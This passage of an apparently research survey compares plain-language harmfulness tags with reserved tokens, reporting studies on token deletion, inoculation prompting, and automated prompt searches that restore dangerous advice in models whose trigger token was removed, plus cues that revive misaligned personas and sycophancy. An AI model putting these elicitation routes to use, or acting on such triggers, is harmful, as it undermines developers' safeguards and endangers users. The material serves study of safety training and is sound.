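A developer could test how much a descriptive tag's meaning depends on its wording by using a description that contradicts the labels. They would train three models on the same text, with a labeller that flags only insults. They would tag the flagged text "This post is insulting" for one model, "This post is dangerous" for another, and with a reserved token for the third. They would then compare each tag's probability after a harmless insult and after calm instructions for disabling a smoke alarm. If the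 "dangerous" tag is likelier after the instructions, the corpus's use of the word has outweighed the labels. Repeating the comparison at several points in training would show how much tagged text is needed before the tag follows the labels. The closest existing evidence, the tests of the quarantine token with synonyms and negations, comes from fine-tuning.

A fair test of how a system handles the same message in different dialects needs many examples. With ten dialects, 100 harmless messages in each and the same true error rate of 10% for all, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that chance alone produces an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst results. They recommend about 200 cases per dialect to detect a dialect on which the system does 10 points worse than on the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

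## Who can invoke or block a tag after deployment?

Anyone who can write a prompt can invoke a plain-language tag. Whoever runs the tokeniser controls a reserved token, so a developer can withhold it from users or delete it before release. Deleting the token removes one way to trigger the tagged behaviour, but the behaviour remains in the model's weights. Fine-tuning experiments show that ordinary text can sometimes still trigger it, depending partly on how the token got its embedding.

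### Who controls the model's input

Suppose a company runs a chat service on a model trained with a harmfulness tag. If the tag is "This is a toxic post", any user can type it. The company can filter that sentence out of prompts, but the model has also learned from ordinary text what "toxic" means, so a paraphrase may have much the same effect.

If the tag is token 50,001, typing "50,001" only produces the tokens for those digits. But typing the token's name can produce the tag itself, because some tokenisers convert a reserved token's name into its number wherever the name occurs. The company has to turn this off for text that comes from users.

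Lee and colleagues tested both settings on their 14-billion-parameter model, which refuses questions about hazardous biology unless the operator supplies a reserved token. The model refused 86.3% of the questions without the token, 88.8% when the token appeared in the user's question, and 97.3% when the tokeniser split the token's name into five ordinary pieces. The token presumably didn't work in the user's question because fine-tuning had always placed it directly before the answer, where only the operator's software can write.

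Harmfulness tags from pretraining may lack this protection. Maini and colleagues insert their tags throughout unsafe passages, so a tag in the middle of a user's message would look much as it did in training.

As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a developer can also stop a model from generating a reserved token, which prevents the model from putting itself into the tagged context. To block a descriptive tag, the developer would have to block a sequence of common words that also occur in harmless replies.

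### What deletion removes

Each token has an input row, called its embedding, and an output row, which the model uses to calculate how likely the token is to come next. Deleting a token removes both rows, which in a model that uses vectors of 4,096 numbers is 8,192 numbers out of billions. The weights that turn the token's embedding into hostile text remain, and any other input that produces a similar internal state can still activate them.

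How much a developer can delete depends on how the tag steers the model. In Korbak and colleagues' scheme, the operator blocks the bad token during generation and never supplies it as input, so the developer could delete both its input row and its output row. Maini and colleagues' decoder needs the probability of the unsafe tag at every step, so the developer could delete only the input row. If the model uses the same row for input and output, as some models do, the developer could delete neither.

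### Training a token and then deleting it

The most detailed test of deletion comes from a fine-tuning method that Africa and Holmes call neologism inoculation prompting. It works like the inoculation prompting described earlier, except that the label on the bad examples is a new token:

1. **Train the token.** The researchers add a token to a finished model, copy its two rows from the word "thing", and freeze everything else. They then train the two rows on about 1,000 requests, each paired with a reckless answer and a safe one. The model has to use the new token to name the behaviour in an answer, for example, or say which of two answers contains more of it.
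2. **Fine-tune the model.** They freeze the two rows and fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples. The token is the entire system prompt for the reckless answers. Safe answers under various other prompts make up half of the training examples.
3. **Delete the token.** They remove its two rows before deployment.

The first step minimises

loss = −log p(answer | question) + 0.1 × Σ max(0, ‖v‖ − m)²

The sum runs over the two new rows v, and m is the median length of the embeddings in the vocabulary. This second term keeps the new rows from growing much longer than ordinary ones. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so the token should come to represent recklessness instead of a topic.

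Africa and Holmes applied the method to three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Their main tests used reckless advice about extreme sports, personal finance and medicine. Every training answer also included historical background, a harmless trait the model was supposed to keep.

#### English labels and new tokens compared

A two-by-two comparison separates the effect of training the label in advance from the effect of making it impossible to type. Two models learned with an English sentence asking for dangerous advice as the label, and the other two with a new token that cannot be typed. In each pair, only one model's label had first been trained on the matched answers.

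In the table, leakage is how dangerous the model's advice is, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt doesn't ask for dangerous advice. The trigger rate is the share of answers to eight unrelated questions that are misaligned when a user types the English label or a close variant. Both are averages over the sports and finance tasks in the three models.

| Label during fine-tuning | Leakage, untrained label | Leakage, trained label | Trigger rate, untrained label | Trigger rate, trained label |
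|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence | 0.126 | 0.123 | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| New token | 0.152 | 0.129 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The new token has an advantage over the English label in trigger rate but not in leakage. All four leakage figures are far below the 0.43 to 0.89 measured on the sports task without a label. Training the token reduced its leakage by 0.023 on average, but OLMo accounted for nearly three quarters of that reduction, and the ranges across repeated runs overlapped in three of the six combinations of model and task.

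Training the English label made it a stronger trigger, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers trained the label through an add-on with 1.4 to 2.1 million parameters, while the token's two rows have about 10,000. In Qwen, the add-on alone made 71% to 75% of answers misaligned under the typed label, before the model was trained on any of the harmful fine-tuning data.

### Why an untypeable token can still be reachable

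The table's trigger rate covers only English requests for the behaviour, which makes the untrained token look almost as secure as the trained one. The untrained token kept the embedding of "thing", so typing that word gave the model nearly the same input as the token. In Qwen, typing "thing" raised the danger of sports advice by 0.47 over the original model, compared with 0.52 for the token. Gemma behaved similarly. After training on the matched answers, typing "thing" no longer brought the behaviour back in any of the three models.

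Even when the token had a random embedding, which corresponds to no word, typed text still raised danger by 0.27 in Qwen. The model's behaviour apparently depended partly on the system prompt being just one token long, which other tokens can imitate. Africa and Holmes measured this by putting 500 random vocabulary tokens in the system prompt, one at a time, and recording how the model's internal state changed. A typical vocabulary token reproduced 77% to 100% of the change made by the token copied from "thing", 45% to 98% of the change made by the token with the random embedding, and 12% to 40% of the change made by the trained token.

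Initialising the token from a relevant word made it easier to trigger by typing. When the researchers started it from "dangerous" and then trained it as usual, Gemma's trigger rate rose to 23%, compared with no more than 8% for the tokens that started from "thing". In Qwen, the most effective typed prompt produced a danger score of 0.55. A developer who initialises a harmfulness tag from "toxic" and "abusive", as the first section suggested, may therefore let users invoke it by typing related words. Lee and colleagues also started their token from related words in two models, but they report typing tests only for a model whose token did not start that way.

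Being untypeable therefore doesn't make a token opaque to the rest of the vocabulary. To measure how far a label is from anything a user can type, Africa and Holmes compared the model's internal state under the token with its states under about 1,040 typed prompts:

isolation = distance from the token's state to the nearest typed state / median distance from a typed state to its nearest neighbour

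The trained token scored 7.9 in Qwen, 2.7 in Gemma and 22.4 in OLMo. The token copied from "thing" scored 1.3 or less, which is within the normal range for typed prompts. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the trained token scored 3.5, 0.8 and 1.3 in the three models, so most of the separation developed while the model learned to misbehave under the token.

The embedding table is a poor guide to whether a tag is reachable. In OLMo, the trained token's input row stayed close to that of "thing", with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but its internal state was the most isolated of the three. A developer has to test the finished model to find out whether the tag can be reached.

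### How much of the behaviour came back

Africa and Holmes tried 21 typed prompts on each model, excluding requests to play a role. On sports and finance, the most effective prompt raised danger over the original model by at most 0.02 when the label was a trained token, and by 0.17 to 0.51 when it was an English sentence. The token was less protective on medical advice, where the increase was 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 for the sentence.

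These scores can miss harm because they also count absurd advice that nobody would follow. A stricter measure counts only answers that are both dangerous and believable. On that measure, one typed prompt raised Gemma's rate on sports by 37 percentage points. The researchers designed the measure after seeing some of the results, so this finding is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests.

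An automated search with access to the model's weights found more. The table gives the highest share of believable dangerous answers that any of the search's prompts produced.

| Model | Sports | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4% | 6% |
| Gemma | 71% | 53% |
| OLMo | 42% | 25% |

Before harmful fine-tuning, the original models gave such answers 4% to 16% of the time under the same prompts. In Gemma, prompts found on the model with the English label also worked on the model with the deleted token, at rates of 44% and 41%, so an attacker may not need the deployed model's weights.

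These prompts brought the model's state no closer to the token's state than ordinary typed text did, so the search had found another way to produce the behaviour rather than a substitute for the token. Putting the deleted rows back also restored the behaviour. A developer might want that for dual-use knowledge, such as how to find security flaws, because they could give trusted users a copy of the model with the rows and everyone else a copy without them.

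Deleting weights blocks dangerous answers more effectively than deleting a token. Africa and Holmes compared their method with GRAFT, which sends what the model learns from harmful examples into a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters before deployment. Under the same kind of search, GRAFT models gave believable dangerous answers at most 2.5% of the time. But in two of the three models, GRAFT preserved less of the harmless habit of including historical background in sports answers. In Gemma, 13% of sports answers still included it, compared with 89% when the token was deleted. In OLMo, GRAFT preserved more of the habit, with 76% compared with 49%.

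#### Failures on sycophancy and harassment

The token did not contain every behaviour. In one task, the models learned to agree with users' wrong answers. After inoculation with the token, Qwen still agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers under prompts that didn't ask for agreement, barely less than the 29.8% with no label. OLMo agreed more often with the token (18.1%) than with no label (14.9%). The English label worked better than the token in both models, with rates of 17.7% for Qwen and 14.7% for OLMo.

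In this task too, users couldn't reach the token's state by typing, but fine-tuning had made the models agree more often even without the label. Making a tag unreachable protects against people who try to invoke it, but it doesn't prevent behaviour that also occurs without the tag.

Harassment is the task closest to what toxicity tags usually mark. Its training data was abusive replies to people's opinions. When a user typed the English request for abuse, models inoculated with the token scored 41 to 54 out of 100 for harassment, compared with 25 to 26 for models inoculated with the English label. The original Qwen and OLMo models also produced abuse when given this request, so some of the abuse didn't come from the fine-tuning.

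The models may also have learned to associate the token with the wrong concept. In the matched pairs, one reply was abusive and the other was a civil version written by a language model, so the two differed in style as well as hostility. When asked to name the behaviour in a reply, the models gave the right word only 44% of the time.

### A reserved token as a password

A developer can also combine a reserved token with plain language, but the model may not learn to rely on the token. When Africa and Holmes added their new token to an English request for dangerous advice, the model mostly learned to respond to the English, and Gemma's trigger rate was 28%.

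Dymkiewicz and colleagues avoid this by including training examples that have the English label but not the token. Their label asks for the unwanted behaviour "only when" a password is present. Most of the training answers show the behaviour under the correct password, but 374 of the 5,000 examples pair the same English request with a wrong password or none, and give a clean answer. The model therefore can't predict the data well from the English alone.

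The main experiments used a rare but ordinary word as the password, which any user who knew it could type. When Africa and Holmes repeated the method on sports and finance, close variants of the password raised danger by 0.14 to 0.55, so blocking only the exact word was not enough.

In a small pilot, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the word with a reserved token from Llama 3.1's existing vocabulary. The unwanted behaviour was a poetic writing style, and the score runs from 0 to 100.

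| Prompt | Poetic style |
|---|---|
| English request with the reserved token | 74.4 |
| English request without the token (highest of 12 versions) | 17.3 |
| Ordinary assistant prompt with the token | 20.0 |

The token triggered the behaviour, and altered spellings of its name didn't. But the pilot was a single training run on a harmless trait in an 8-billion-parameter model. An ordinary word gave similar results in the same setup, with a score of 70.2 when it was present and at most 15.7 when it was missing or altered, so the pilot doesn't show that a reserved token restricts access better than a word. It suggests that a reserved token with no special training can serve as a password if the training data contains the right contrasts.

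### Cues that work like tags

Withholding a token does not remove the other features that distinguish harmful training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an unlabeled mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, no more than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the prompt resembled the coding examples, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Although no developer had written a tag, the code's format worked like a descriptive one that any user could supply.

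Further training on clean data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the cue was present, about ten times as often as without it.

An inoculation prompt can become a strong cue. After training on one dataset in the study, GPT-4.1 said it was Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name. After inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers, but the rate was close to 100% when the training prompt was restored. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, although the rates varied greatly between training runs.

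In experiments where models learned to answer trivia questions wrongly, two changes to the training data lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1's rate was 11.6% when it trained on wrong answers it had written itself under that prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when it trained on another model's reasoning as well as its answers, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment where the answers came from a model that didn't reason first.

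In a tagged pretraining corpus, abusive forum posts similarly share a layout, slang and usernames. A developer can delete the harmfulness tag but can't stop a user from copying these features. However, none of these experiments involved pretraining, and a model that sees the tag from the start might rely more on it and less on such cues.

### What users can do with a readable tag

Descriptive tags are easy to misuse because they are in plain language, but this also lets people outside the company examine them. Li and colleagues' model, for instance, writes "Unsafe" and a category of harm after a passage, so a nurse who sees that label on a description of surgery can tell that it is wrong. The nurse could not interpret a reserved token in the same place without documentation from the developer.

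Asking a model what a reserved token means is an unreliable way to find out what the token does. Africa and Holmes asked each model one-word questions about the sports token 90 times before fine-tuning. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance" (24 times), and it said "risky" only 4 times. Gemma tended to answer "understand", and OLMo answered "entity" or "object". The token still kept the trigger rate at or below 6% in all three models, so a token can work even when the model can't explain it.

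Tagging mistakes are harder to correct than to spot. A user can reword a descriptive tag in the prompt, for example by asking for a non-toxic post that may still describe injuries. The rewording may help if the model understands the extra words, but it doesn't change which training documents carried the tag. Reserved tokens have the same problem. The boundary between hazardous and harmless biology differs between a hospital and a public website, and Lee and colleagues know of no way to move it for their token without re-marking the documents and retraining the model.

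The difference in who can use the tags is clearest for steering. Any user of a model like Prabhumoye and colleagues' could put the non-toxic sentence in a prompt, and a researcher who needed abusive examples to test a filter could use the toxic one. Both would need the operator's help to use Korbak and colleagues' reserved tokens. Researchers wrote the prompts in all these studies, so we don't know how well ordinary users would steer a model with readable tags.

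An operator can give users some control over a reserved token by offering it as a setting. In a scheme with two tokens, the service could insert the good token when a user ticks a box, while the public copy of the model has no embedding rows for the bad one. Users could then ask for safer text without knowing the token's name, but only if the operator provides the box.
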